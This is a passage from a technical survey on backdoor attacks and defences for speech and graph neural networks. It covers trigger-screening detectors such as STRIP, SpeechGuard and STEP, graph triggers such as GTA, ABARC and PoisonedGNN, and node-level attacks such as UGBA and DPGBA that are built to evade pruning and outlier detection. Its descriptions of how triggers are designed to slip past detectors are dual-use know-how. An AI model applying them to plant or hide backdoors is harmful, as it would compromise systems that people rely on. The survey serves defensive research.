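Input screening checks each recording as it arrives and flags those that seem to contain a trigger, so a company can use it even on a rented model that it can't inspect or retrain. It changes neither the recordings nor the model, whereas low-pass filtering, voice activity detection and voice anonymization change every recording, including harmless ones, and fine-pruning changes the model. Like filtering live input, screening leaves the backdoor in place.

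Two papers posted in 2026 describe screening systems for audio. STEP, posted in March, is the detector that Wang and colleagues tested on recordings with room echo. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) was posted in July but is the manuscript of a 2024 conference paper, so STEP is the newer design. SpeechGuard adapts STRIP, an earlier defence for images, and STEP extends the same idea.

### Mixing pictures to expose a trigger

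A trigger that overrides everything else in a picture should also override a second picture laid on top of it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *STRIP* with a handwritten-digit classifier whose backdoor makes it output "7" whenever a small square appears in the corner. When they blended a normal 8 with other digits, the output varied, but when they blended an 8 that had the square with the same digits, the output was always 7.

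STRIP turns this into a score by making N blended copies of an input and averaging the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions:

H = (1/N) Σₙ ( −Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ )

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i for copy n. A copy the model is certain about adds nothing to H, while one split evenly between two answers adds 1 bit. A low H is suspicious because blending normally makes a model unsure. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not whether its answer changes between copies, so a model that answered 5, 3 and 0 with certainty for three copies would also score zero.

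The owner sets the threshold using only clean pictures, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. At this setting, STRIP missed at most 1.85% of triggered pictures across three datasets. For traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

### Why the image methods don't carry over

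Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, tried the simplest translation to sound, which is to add other clips to the incoming one. They used spoken digits with a noise trigger. With 3% false alarms, the method missed 5.3% of triggered clips on one network and 5.45% on another. (Their headline figure of 3.55% leaves out triggered clips that failed to fool the first network.)

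Simply adding two audio clips together doesn't account for differences in loudness. Images share a fixed range of brightness, but audio clips can differ in volume, so a loud clip can drown out a quiet one, which may hardly change the combined sound.

Triggers that alter the whole recording are harder to detect by mixing in other audio. A steady tone remains when another voice is added, but a sad voice mixed with a cheerful one no longer sounds clearly sad. Schoof and colleagues found that this kind of mixing failed to detect their emotion triggers. Even when they allowed one type of error in 25% or 50% of cases, the other type remained common.

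Wang and colleagues tested three other image defences on seven audio backdoors. They measured how often each defence ranked a random triggered clip as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 50%. SCALE-UP, which brightens an image and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, scored 50%. The audio equivalent of brightening is raising the volume, but the speech model adjusts every clip to a standard level, which cancels the change. On a different model without this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 98%.

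NEO, which covers small patches of an image, also scored about 50%. For audio, it replaced 100-millisecond pieces with noise. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to triggers that span the whole recording, which replacing a single piece cannot remove. But NEO also failed on the tone and the environmental sound, perhaps because those triggers lasted much longer than 100 milliseconds.

TeCo, which applies corruptions such as blurring, ranked clean audio clips as more suspicious than triggered ones for six of the seven triggers. A blurred picture of a dog still looks like a dog, but the nearest equivalent for sound, a low-pass filter, can remove the consonants that distinguish words. Reversing TeCo's ranking would give scores of 79% to 95% on those six triggers but only 15% on the seventh, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether to reverse it.

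### SpeechGuard: mixing at a controlled loudness

SpeechGuard keeps STRIP's entropy score but controls the volume of the added sound. For each incoming clip x, it adds a stored clip p, scaled by

α = √( E(x) / (10^(q/10) · E(p)) )

where E is a clip's total energy and q is the chosen signal-to-noise ratio. Xin and Lv used 10 decibels, so the added clip always had a tenth of the incoming clip's power. They used 100 stored clips for mixing and 1,000 clean clips to set the threshold. The defender does not need to see inside the model but does need its probability for every answer, which many commercial services don't provide.

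They tested ten-word recognition with a 1% poisoning rate. The table shows the share of triggered Speech Commands clips that the detector missed.

| Trigger | Convolutional network, 1% false alarms | Convolutional network, 5% false alarms | Attention network, 1% false alarms | Attention network, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.55% |
| Environmental sound, such as a whistle | 1.5% | 0.75% | 16.1% | 6.5% |
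| 6 kHz pulse | 0.7% | 0.1% | 9.95% | 5.2% |

Environmental sounds on the attention network were the hardest to detect, including on a set of spoken digits, where 11.4% were missed at a 1% false alarm rate. The paper describes the 6 kHz pulse as ultrasonic, but people can easily hear that frequency. All three triggers are added sounds, which mixing handles best, so the results don't show how well the method detects triggers based on pitch, emotion or echo. Xin and Lv also did not run plain STRIP on the same models, so it is unclear whether controlling the loudness helped.

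SpeechGuard then tries to repair flagged clips instead of rejecting them. A second network predicts which cells of the spectrogram contain more speech than trigger. SpeechGuard keeps those cells, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into sound. This cut the attack success rate from at least 98% to between 0.4% and 9.4%. After the repair, the model recognized the right word in 86% to 95% of clips when the trigger was an environmental sound or the pulse, but in as few as 61% when it was random noise, which overlaps with more of the speech.

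The repair network would be hard to train in practice. Xin and Lv trained it on 100 triggered clips paired with clean counterparts. A company under attack would have to catch that many, and it would not have the same recordings without the trigger. Xin and Lv suggest using clean clips with the same label, but the company would then have to know which word each speaker really said, and another recording of that word would have a different spectrogram.

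### STEP: looking for answers that change too little or too much

STEP needs only the model's final answer, not its probabilities. It adds a second test for triggers that mixing would mask, based on the observation that many triggers are more fragile than speech.

1. In the mixing test, the system blends the clip with random clean speech at three strengths, five times each, and records how often the answer changes. Normal speech should give way to the other voice, while a strong added trigger should not.
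2. In the distortion test, the system makes 11 milder changes, such as adding noise or another room's echo, filtering, resampling and altering the speed. A good model should still recognize normal speech, but a delicate trigger may stop working, so the answer changes back.
3. For each test, a program that has learned the usual pattern from clean clips scores how unusual the new pattern is.
4. The system combines the two scores as (1 − β) · distortion score + β · mixing score. The weight β favours whichever score varies less on clean clips.
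5. The system flags the clip if the result exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets on separate clean clips to give the desired false-alarm rate.

The example below uses invented figures, with equal weights and a threshold of 0.4.

| Clip | Answers changed by mixing | Answers changed by distortion | Mixing score | Distortion score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speech | 9 of 15 | 1 of 11 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
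| Speech with a tone trigger | 1 of 15 | 2 of 11 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Speech with a room-echo trigger | 9 of 15 | 7 of 11 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

The system passes the normal clip and flags the other two, because the tone trigger still works after mixing and the echo trigger stops working under distortion.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on a network that identifies 251 audiobook readers. These are the equal error rates, here for false alarms and misses:

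| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Environmental sound | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| "Ultrasonic" tone | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Guitar effects | 19.0% | 8.1% |
| Room echo | 30.2% | 7.5% |
| Emotion | 29.7% | 6.8% |
| Average | 13.5% | 4.5% |

STEP is only slightly better than STRIP at detecting triggers that add a sound. It is much better at detecting triggers that change the whole recording, although it still performs worst on these. The "ultrasonic" label is again doubtful, because the audiobook dataset is sampled at 16 kHz.

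The distortion test accounts for most of the gain. With mixing alone, the equal error rate was 45.3% for the emotion trigger and 43.9% for the room echo trigger, close to guessing. With distortion alone, it was 6.6% for both, slightly better than the complete system, probably because the complete system averages in an uninformative mixing score. But distortion alone had an error rate of 17.5% on the tone trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger needs both tests.

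The average error stayed between 3.6% and 4.4% when the researchers changed either the network or the task. It rose to 10.6% and 11.7% on two other networks that recognize a dozen types of command. On speaker verification it was 1.2%, but there the researchers tested only the cluster attack by Zhai and colleagues, which uses simple tones as triggers.

STEP also flagged every triggered clip that still fooled the model after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded on three phones. The test included no clean recordings made in the same room, so a detector that flagged everything would also have scored 100%, and STEP's false-alarm rate over the air is unknown.

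STEP makes 26 extra predictions per clip. Wang and colleagues note that a server can run them together as one batch, but neither they nor Xin and Lv report a measured delay.

### An attacker who knows about the screening

Neither paper tested an attacker who was trying to evade its detector. Gao, Xu and colleagues did test such an attacker against STRIP, using images. They trained a backdoored model to give random answers when triggered pictures were blended with others. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and STRIP could no longer separate triggered pictures from clean ones. But the average entropy of clean pictures rose above 3 bits, from about 1.1 in a similar model without this training. An owner who knew the normal range would suspect the model but couldn't pick out the triggered inputs.

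Attackers may be able to evade detection by using a weaker trigger. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), where ASR means "attack success rate", reports that triggered and clean inputs overlap under STRIP when the attacker makes the trigger less dominant. STEP's tests used strong backdoors, with a 20% poisoning rate and success rates of at least 95.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that evading both of STEP's tests would be difficult, since a trigger that survives distortion will tend to dominate a mixture as well. But ordinary speech survives mild distortion and doesn't dominate when mixed with another voice, so a sound can clearly have one property without the other. One person's natural voice, used as a trigger, might behave the same way without any special training, but nobody has tested STEP against such a trigger.

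### A million requests a day

Suppose a voice service receives a million requests a day, 100 of which contain a trigger. The first row below uses STEP's average equal error rate. The other two rows assume that the detector still catches 90% of triggered clips at lower false-alarm rates, which is optimistic because misses normally rise as false alarms fall.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged | Triggered requests caught | Share of alarms that are real |
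|---|---|---|---|
| 4.54% | about 45,400 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, staff who reviewed every alarm would listen to about 110 harmless recordings for each real attack. If the model had no backdoor, all 10,000 alarms would be false.

The published tests don't come close to a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. With 1,000 clean clips, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the ten most suspicious clips, and 1,000 clips are too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. When STRIP was tested on one digit model, the entropy threshold for a 0.05% false-alarm rate came out below zero. Entropy can't be negative, so the detector would never flag anything at that threshold.

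Some users probably get more false alarms than others. If a model barely recognizes someone because of a strong accent or a noisy kitchen, a mild distortion may change its answer, just as it would for audio with a fragile trigger. Asking that person to repeat the request might only produce another false alarm. Neither paper breaks down false alarms by speaker.

SpeechGuard's repair step reduces the harm from false alarms, since users whose audio is flagged still get an answer. When Xin and Lv ran clean clips through it, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the trigger. At 10,000 false alarms a day, that means roughly 60 to 3,650 extra recognition errors.

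A service could get more from the alarms by counting them for each answer the model gives than by acting on each one. False alarms should be spread across many answers, whereas a backdoor with a fixed target sends every triggered clip to the same answer. In a system with 251 speakers, 10,000 false alarms would average about 40 per speaker, so 90 extra alarms for one speaker would stand out. Neither paper tested this method, which would help expose a backdoored model but too late to stop the first attacks.

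### Whole sentences

The evidence for both systems comes from short commands, spoken digits and speaker recognition, and doesn't cover open transcription. STEP checks whether the answer changed, which is easy to judge when the answer is one word or name. In a 20-word sentence, slight noise often changes at least one word, so nearly every clip could count as changed. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how similar the transcripts are instead, but leave this to future work.

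Transcript similarity would be a poor way to detect a backdoor that changes only one word. Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) built one for Whisper and two other transcription models in *GhostWord*. A short burst of faint noise over any word makes the model replace it with the attacker's word, such as "allowed" for "denied". In a 20-word transcript, this changes 5% of the words, the same as one ordinary transcription error. The attack succeeded 89.3% of the time on average in digital tests.

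Voice activity detection barely affected the backdoor, because the noise lies within the speech. Four methods of retraining or pruning the model cut the attack's average success rate to 29.1%, but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. Nafez and colleagues call for defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. Input screening meets that requirement, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Xin and Lv tested their systems on a backdoor of this kind.

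## Small planted subgraphs in graph classification

In models that classify whole graphs, the usual backdoor trigger is a small subgraph planted among the existing nodes. Detectors such as STRIP are hard to adapt to graphs because, as Xi, Pang and colleagues point out in *Graph Backdoor* (2020), two graphs are difficult to mix meaningfully.

### Four nodes out of twenty

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, describe the simplest version. The attacker chooses a pattern of links for a few nodes. In each poisoned graph, they pick that many nodes at random, replace only the links among those nodes with the pattern, and change the graph's label to the target label. After normal training, the attacker can plant the same pattern in any graph they want the model to misclassify.

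Suppose a graph has 20 nodes and the trigger has four. The graph has 190 pairs of nodes that could be linked, and only six of those pairs lie within the trigger, so the attacker changes at most six links. But many networks classify a graph by averaging the embeddings of all its nodes, and the four trigger nodes supply a fifth of that average. If each node's embedding were the single number 1 and the trigger raised four of them to 6, the average would double:

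(16 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 20 = 2

The effect can also spread, because nodes linked to the trigger absorb its new values through neighbour averaging.

### Payments, fake accounts and physicists

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets. In the Bitcoin set, each graph shows a transaction and the others linked to it by flows of money, and the model classifies the transaction as legal or illegal. In the Twitter set, each graph shows an account with its followers and the accounts it follows, and the model classifies the account as fake or real. In COLLAB, each graph shows a researcher's co-authors, and the model assigns the researcher to one of three fields of physics.

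The poisoning rate was 5%, and the trigger contained about 80% of the possible links among its nodes. The last three rows cover only graphs whose true label is not the target label.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graphs | 658 | 1,481 | 5,000 |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Clean accuracy, original model | 73% | 71% | 78% |
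| Clean accuracy, backdoored model | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Target label, original model, no trigger | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Target label, original model, trigger | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Target label, backdoored model, trigger | 78% | 82% | 75% |

The second-to-last row shows that the backdoor contributes much more on Twitter than on the other datasets, even though the attack success rates in the last row look similar. On Twitter, the backdoor adds 58 percentage points to the trigger's effect on a clean model, compared with 27 on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB. The Bitcoin classifier was also weak before any attack, passing 40% of illegal transactions.

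When the researchers drew a new random pattern of the same size and density for every Twitter graph, the attack still succeeded 81% of the time, so the model does not seem to memorize an exact pattern. It may have learned to react to any patch with unusually many links. That would explain why success on Twitter fell to 28% when they placed the trigger on nodes that were already densely linked, where it changed little.

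Searching for dense patches is an unreliable way to find the trigger, because real groups of friends and co-authors are dense too. A search program given the trigger's size found it in only 2% to 13% of graphs. Deleting the patches the program found lowered clean accuracy to between 53% and 59%, and the attack still succeeded at least 71% of the time.

One model can also carry several such backdoors. *BadImplant* (2026) adds new subgraphs instead of replacing existing links, and gives each trigger its own target label. It reports that the attack achieves high success rates for every target label across five datasets and withstands fine-pruning.

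### Voting over partial copies

Zhang and colleagues' main defence is randomized subsampling. The system makes 100 copies of each incoming graph. In each copy, it keeps a random 10% of the node pairs as they are, linked or not, and deletes any links between the other pairs. The model labels every copy, and the system outputs the majority label. If the trigger is small, many copies contain no part of it.

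This gives a mathematical guarantee for small triggers. Let p be the share of copies of the clean graph that receive the winning label, and q the share of copies that include none of the trigger's pairs. In the worst case, every copy with even one of those pairs switches to the attacker's label. The original label still wins if

p − (1 − q) > ½

In the 20-node example, a four-node trigger has six pairs, and q is about 53%. The label is safe if more than 97% of the clean copies agree. A five-node trigger has ten pairs, which lowers q to 34%, so even a unanimous vote would not guarantee safety. A larger graph does not help, because each pair still has a 10% chance of being in a copy. At this setting, the guarantee cannot cover a trigger of more than four nodes, such as the 13-node Twitter trigger.

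The vote can work even without a guarantee, because a few of the trigger's links may not activate the backdoor. On Twitter, it reduced the attack success rate by 39 percentage points and clean accuracy by two. But when the trigger grew from 20% to 30% of the average graph, or about 19 nodes, the vote made almost no difference.

The owner also has to train the model on subsampled graphs. When Zhang and colleagues skipped this step, the backdoored model's clean accuracy was 43% and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. The defence is therefore a poor fit for someone who downloads a finished model.

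### A trigger fitted to each graph

Defenders can look for a pattern shared by all the poisoned graphs. Xi and colleagues avoid creating one with GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), which makes a different trigger for each graph. In their setup, the attacker publishes a general-purpose graph network, and a developer adds a classifier and fine-tunes the whole system for a particular task.

A second network, the generator, examines a few nodes in a graph, three by default, along with their surroundings. It then proposes new links and features for those nodes. The attacker trains the generator and the graph network together, alternating between two losses:

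attack loss = average of ‖ f(G with trigger) − f(G′) ‖

retention loss = average of ‖ f(G) − f₀(G) ‖

Here f is the backdoored network and f₀ is the original. In the attack loss, G′ is a graph from the target class and G is a graph from any other class, so minimizing this loss makes the embeddings of triggered graphs resemble those of target-class graphs. The retention loss keeps the embeddings of clean graphs from every class close to the original ones. Neither loss depends on the developer's classifier, which the attacker has not seen.

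The table shows results for molecules after the network was transferred to a new task. AIDS contains active and inactive compounds, Toxicant contains toxic and harmless ones, and ChEMBL contains 456,000 molecules that other researchers had used to train a public model. The fixed trigger is a fully connected subgraph whose nodes all have the same features.

| Original training data | Developer's task | Success, fixed trigger | Success, GTA | Drop in clean accuracy, GTA |
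|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicant | AIDS | 89.4% | 98.0% | 1.4 points |
| AIDS | Toxicant | 80.2% | 99.8% | 0.4 points |
| ChEMBL | AIDS | 92.0% | 99.0% | 1.2 points |
| ChEMBL | Toxicant | 83.5% | 96.4% | 0.1 points |

The backdoor survived the developer's fine-tuning and worked with three other kinds of classifier, with success rates from 90.1% to 99.5%. But the attacker knew the task in advance and had a sample equal to 1% of the task's data. With a sample of 0.2%, GTA still succeeded at least 91.4% of the time. The attack on speech models by Yun and colleagues needed no knowledge of later tasks, but the attacker could only ruin the output without controlling what replaced it.

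The results also lack a control that Zhang and colleagues included, testing the triggers on a clean model. The generator searches for changes that move a graph towards the target class, as in an adversarial attack, so some of its triggers might also cause a clean model to misclassify graphs. The published formulas do not rule this out. The retention loss is already zero for the original network, so the formulas do not fully explain how the network itself acquires the backdoor.

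Fitting the trigger to each graph helps it evade inspection. A Neural Cleanse search gave similar results for a clean network and one backdoored with GTA. Xi and colleagues think this is because each graph may have its own shortcut to the target class.

### Changing features within limits

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, argue that altered links are easy to notice in a graph with only a dozen nodes. Their attack on whole graphs, ABARC, leaves the links alone and changes the features of a randomly chosen fifth of the nodes. It sets three limits:

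- The graph's features before and after the change must have a cosine similarity above a threshold, which was 0.5 in the main tests.
- Each new value must lie within the range of the existing values.
- A feature that takes only whole numbers must stay a whole number.

With access to 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 96.4% to 100% of the time on datasets of molecules, proteins and fingerprints. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 percentage points. The similarity limit of 0.5 is loose, since it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two lists of features. The attack succeeded less often as the researchers tightened the limit.

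ABARC's success rate also stayed between 94.0% and 98.2% against a vote over partial copies of the graph, compared with 71.4% to 89.3% for GTA and 60.7% to 78.0% for Zhang and colleagues' attack. However, this vote was much milder than the original defence. It deleted 40% of the nodes and blanked 40% of the remaining features, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept only 10% of the node pairs. Sampling nodes is also a poor defence against this trigger, because if a fifth of the nodes carry altered features, about a fifth of the nodes in a random sample will too.

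### Changing the thing behind the graph

A graph trigger is physically realizable only if the attacker can make what the graph represents, such as a group of accounts or a molecule, match the altered file. A fraudster can open several Twitter accounts and have them follow one another, but cannot make 13 randomly chosen followers add or drop each other, and no one can erase a past Bitcoin payment. Zhang and colleagues edit only the file in their experiments, without accounting for these obstacles.

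Two other papers design triggers around the rules of a particular field. *PoisonedGNN* (Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues, 2023) attacks models that inspect circuits, and *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) deals with molecules.

| Attack | What changes | Rule the change must obey |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Links among random nodes | None |
| Xi and colleagues, molecules | Links and features of a few atoms | None from chemistry |
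| Dong and colleagues | Features of a fifth of the nodes | Statistical limits only |
| Xi and colleagues, Android apps | Added calls that do nothing | The app must still work |
| Alrahis and colleagues | Added logic that cancels itself out | The circuit must keep its function |
| *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors* | Attached groups of atoms | The molecule must pass chemistry checks |

### Molecules

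An attack can stay within statistical limits and still produce an impossible molecule. Dong and colleagues illustrate ABARC with a ten-atom molecule in which each atom's features are its atomic number, valence and two-dimensional position. The attack gives two of the atoms identical features, including the same position. Every value is within range and of the right type, but two atoms cannot occupy the same point.

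*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors* screens altered molecules with a set of chemistry checks called ChemGuard before they can enter the training data or reach the model. Earlier attacks lose much of their effect because many of their molecules fail the checks. The paper's own attack, ChemBack, passes them by attaching chemically feasible groups to atoms that can accept them. It then chooses the candidates most similar to clean molecules of the target class. It needs neither access to the victim's model nor a substitute model.

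Such checks therefore help against crude triggers, but not against an attacker who knows some chemistry. A graph that passes them may still describe a compound that no one could make. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that it is fundamentally difficult to verify whether a compound exists for a given graph, and they report no such verification for their own results on molecules.

Plausible triggers can be very small. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) attacks models that generate molecules, to make them produce invalid ones. It uses uncommon but chemically valid fragments from a public dataset as triggers. The attack succeeded 78% of the time with a one-atom trigger and 100% with two or three atoms. It required only the fragment to be plausible, not the whole molecule containing it.

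### Programs that still run

Xi and colleagues did enforce real-world constraints in their test on Android apps, which a malware detector can represent as graphs of which functions call which others. GTA could add only calls that do nothing, and could increase certain instruction counts but never reduce them. The researchers then rebuilt the apps from the altered graphs.

When the attack changed only links, it succeeded 94.3% of the time under the rule and 97.2% when it could edit the graph freely. When it also changed features, the rates were 96.2% and 100%. The dataset had only 211 apps, so these differences are rough, but the rule evidently did not stop the attack.

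The researchers also installed the rebuilt apps on a device, tested their functions and looked for crashes and errors in the logs. They found no problems, and the added calls remained when they converted the apps back into graphs. They concede that a defender who decompiled an app might recognize the useless calls and remove them.

### Circuits that keep their function

Chip companies often buy parts of their designs from outside suppliers. A dishonest supplier could include a hardware Trojan, a malicious addition that leaks secrets or disrupts the chip. The detector GNN4TJ turns the design's code into a graph of how data move through the circuit, then classifies the graph as infected or clean. In Alrahis and colleagues' scenario, the service that trains the detector plants a backdoor in it, and the supplier adds the trigger to an infected design.

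A random subgraph would not work here. When the researchers applied a random method like Zhang and colleagues' to a small standard circuit, the result broke the rules of circuit design. One such rule is that two components must not drive the same wire. They needed extra logic that leaves the circuit's output unchanged, and found it in an even number of inversions:

b ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = b

Here b is one bit, and ⊕ 1 flips it. In their example, the researchers passed the output of an 8-bit adder through 12 rounds of flipping, which returns the original sum but adds a long chain to the graph. Engineers look for parts of a circuit that rarely switch, but inversion makes every bit switch. Adding a constant and then subtracting it would also preserve the sum, but when the researchers tested this, only one bit in eight ever changed. They then checked that the circuits with and without the trigger were functionally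 equivalent.

The evidence that the attack hides Trojans is weak, because the three test sets contained only five, five and eight circuits. The original detector's accuracy was 80%, 80% and 87.5%. The published figures imply that each set had only one circuit without a Trojan, so a detector that labelled every circuit as infected would have had the same accuracy.

The triggers were also large. When they were 20% of the circuit's size, the attack succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, but clean accuracy averaged only 56.7%, low enough that a customer would probably notice. Clean accuracy came close to normal, at 78.1%, only when the trigger was half the size of the circuit.

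A second test targeted software that compares two circuits to detect stolen designs. It used 2,701 pairs, but they all came from 74 versions of three circuits. With a 20% trigger and a 20% poisoning rate, every triggered pair fooled the software, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. A 2% trigger succeeded 67.4% of the time with 10% poisoning and needed 60% poisoning to reach 100%.

In *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023) tried to protect clean accuracy by training a separate network to detect the trigger. The combined system reports a Trojan only if the normal detector finds one and the second network finds no trigger. With 20% triggers, the attack succeeded 80% to 87.5% of the time on the same small test sets, but clean accuracy still fell on two of the three. Gu and colleagues used the same side-by-side design to explain backdoors. A customer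 who inspected the system's structure could see the extra network.

Randomized subsampling failed on circuits. A Trojan is a small subgraph, so most of the sampled fragments missed it and the detector classified every design as clean. Retraining on clean circuits removed the backdoor from two of the three models, but only when it lasted as long as the original training, and a customer able to do that much training would have little reason to outsource it.

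Yang and colleagues list *PoisonedGNN* as the first backdoor attack on a physical graph-network system, but its trigger exists only in the design files. The software that converts a design into logic gates also simplifies it, removing the paired inversions because they have no effect. In Alrahis and colleagues' test, the gate-level designs with and without the trigger came out identical. The finished chip would therefore contain the Trojan but not the trigger. A buyer could also easily defend against the attack by optimizing a suspicious design before running the detector on it. Alrahis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that triggers with conditional statements might survive, but they did not test any.

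## Hard-to-spot triggers in node classification

In the attacks on molecules and circuits, each input was a whole graph. Node classification uses one large graph, such as a citation or social network, and the model labels each node in it. The attacker attaches a few new nodes to the node they want the model to misclassify. In a social network, this could mean linking several fake accounts to a real one.

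Most experiments use the same four public datasets. Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks of 2,708, 19,717 and 169,343 papers. Each paper's features summarize its words, and its label is its subject. The fourth dataset has 89,250 Flickr images, linked if they share something such as a location or a gallery. Researchers usually keep 20% of the nodes out of training. They attach triggers to half of these to measure the attack success rate, and use the other half to measure clean accuracy.

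The attacker plants the backdoor by attaching triggers to some training nodes, called poisoned nodes, and giving those nodes the target label. The attacker can see the training graph but not the design of the victim's model, so they develop the trigger on a substitute model. A trigger normally has three nodes.

### Links between unlike nodes

Linked nodes in real networks tend to be similar, a property called homophily. For example, papers mostly cite papers on related subjects. Early triggers did not preserve this similarity, which made them easy to find.

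Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, compared linked nodes by the cosine similarity of their features:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose four features record whether a paper contains the words "protein", "cell", "galaxy" and "star". A paper with only the first two words has the features (1,1,0,0). Its cosine similarity to a paper with features (0,0,1,1) is 0, because the two papers share no words. Its similarity to a paper with features (1,0,0,0) is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

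Link pruning deletes the links with the lowest scores. Dai and colleagues tested it on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes. Deleting the lowest-scoring 10% cut the success rate of GTA, the attack that generates a trigger for each target, from 94.8% to 1.4%, and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. It also made fixed random subgraphs much less effective as triggers.

These early attacks also needed many poisoned nodes. With 80 poisoned nodes instead of 2,400, GTA succeeded 37.4% of the time, and attacks with fixed subgraphs succeeded less than 0.1% of the time.

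### UGBA: triggers that resemble their target

Dai and colleagues then designed UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) to get past the pruning defence they had just proposed. A small network reads the target's features and produces three trigger nodes to suit it. Slightly simplified, its training minimizes

attack loss + β · Σ max(0, T − sim(u, v))

The attack loss measures how far the stand-in model is from giving the target label. A similarity penalty, weighted by β, is summed over every link inside the trigger and the link from the trigger to the target node. A link adds nothing to the penalty if the similarity between its two nodes is above the threshold T.

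UGBA also chooses which nodes to poison, since a random choice may waste effort on several near-identical ones. The attacker groups the nodes of each class by their embeddings and scores each node:

score = distance from the centre of its group + λ · number of links

A node with a low score is typical and has few links. A rule learned from typical nodes should generalize to other nodes, and a false label harms neighbouring predictions less when the node has few neighbours. The published method picks the nodes with the highest scores, which contradicts this reasoning and is presumably a mistake.

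The researchers poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in PubMed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers. Only about a tenth of the nodes had labels for training, so the number of poisoned nodes equals about 1% of the number of labeled nodes in OGB-arxiv and 4% in Cora.

Averaged over three types of graph network, UGBA succeeded 92.3% to 97.4% of the time without a defence and 90.3% to 98.9% after pruning. GTA succeeded at most 28.1% of the time after pruning. That figure comes from PubMed, which has only three classes, so some of those nodes might have received the target label anyway. *E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also found, in a separate test, that pruning barely affected UGBA.

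### Outlier detection and DPGBA

Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the numbers. The lists (1,1,0,0) and (100,100,0,0) have a similarity of 1, even though no paper in the word example could have a feature of 100. Large values made UGBA's triggers easier for a model to learn, and its training did not penalize them.

*Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) exposed these triggers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each node's features and links, then tries to rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual nodes badly because it learned mostly from normal ones. Removing the 3% of nodes with the largest errors cut UGBA's success rate to zero on all four datasets, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

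Their own attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), trains the trigger generator against a detector. The detector D estimates the probability that a node is real, and its training maximizes

Σ log D(v) + Σ log(1 − D(g))

where v is a real node and g is a trigger node. The generator tries to lower the same sum by making triggers that D mistakes for real nodes. The detector sees only typical real nodes during training. Real datasets contain some odd nodes, and the generator could otherwise pass by imitating those.

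Normal-looking triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn, so the generator is also trained to make the embeddings of triggered nodes resemble one another and those of the target class. This training gives extra weight to target nodes that are hard to misclassify.

DPGBA succeeded 92.6% to 96.7% of the time without a defence and more than 90% of the time with outlier detection. Zhang and Dai poisoned the same number of nodes as Dai and colleagues on Cora and PubMed, but poisoned 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv.

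### RIGBD: removing links at random

The next defence does not rely on what the trigger looks like. If a trigger controls a node's predicted label, removing the link between the trigger and the node should change the prediction sharply. Removing an ordinary link should matter less, because the node's other neighbours usually support the same label.

Testing one link at a time is slow, and it fails when two links join the trigger to the target, since one always remains. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, therefore remove many links at once. Their method, RIGBD, first trains a model on the poisoned graph. It then makes 20 copies of the graph, deletes each link with a probability of one half and scores every node i:

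s(i) = Σₖ KL( pᵢ, pᵢᵏ )

Here pᵢ is the model's prediction on the full graph, pᵢᵏ is its prediction on copy k, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A trigger with one link drops out of about 10 of the 20 copies. A trigger with two links drops out completely in about five.

While scoring, the model uses only each node's neighbours, not the node's own features. Otherwise, deleting neighbours would give the node's own features more weight and change the predictions for clean nodes too.

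RIGBD treats the label of the highest-scoring node as the target label. It then works down the ranking, marking nodes as suspicious until two in a row have other labels. It trains a new model normally on the remaining nodes, while lowering the probability of the target label on the suspicious ones.

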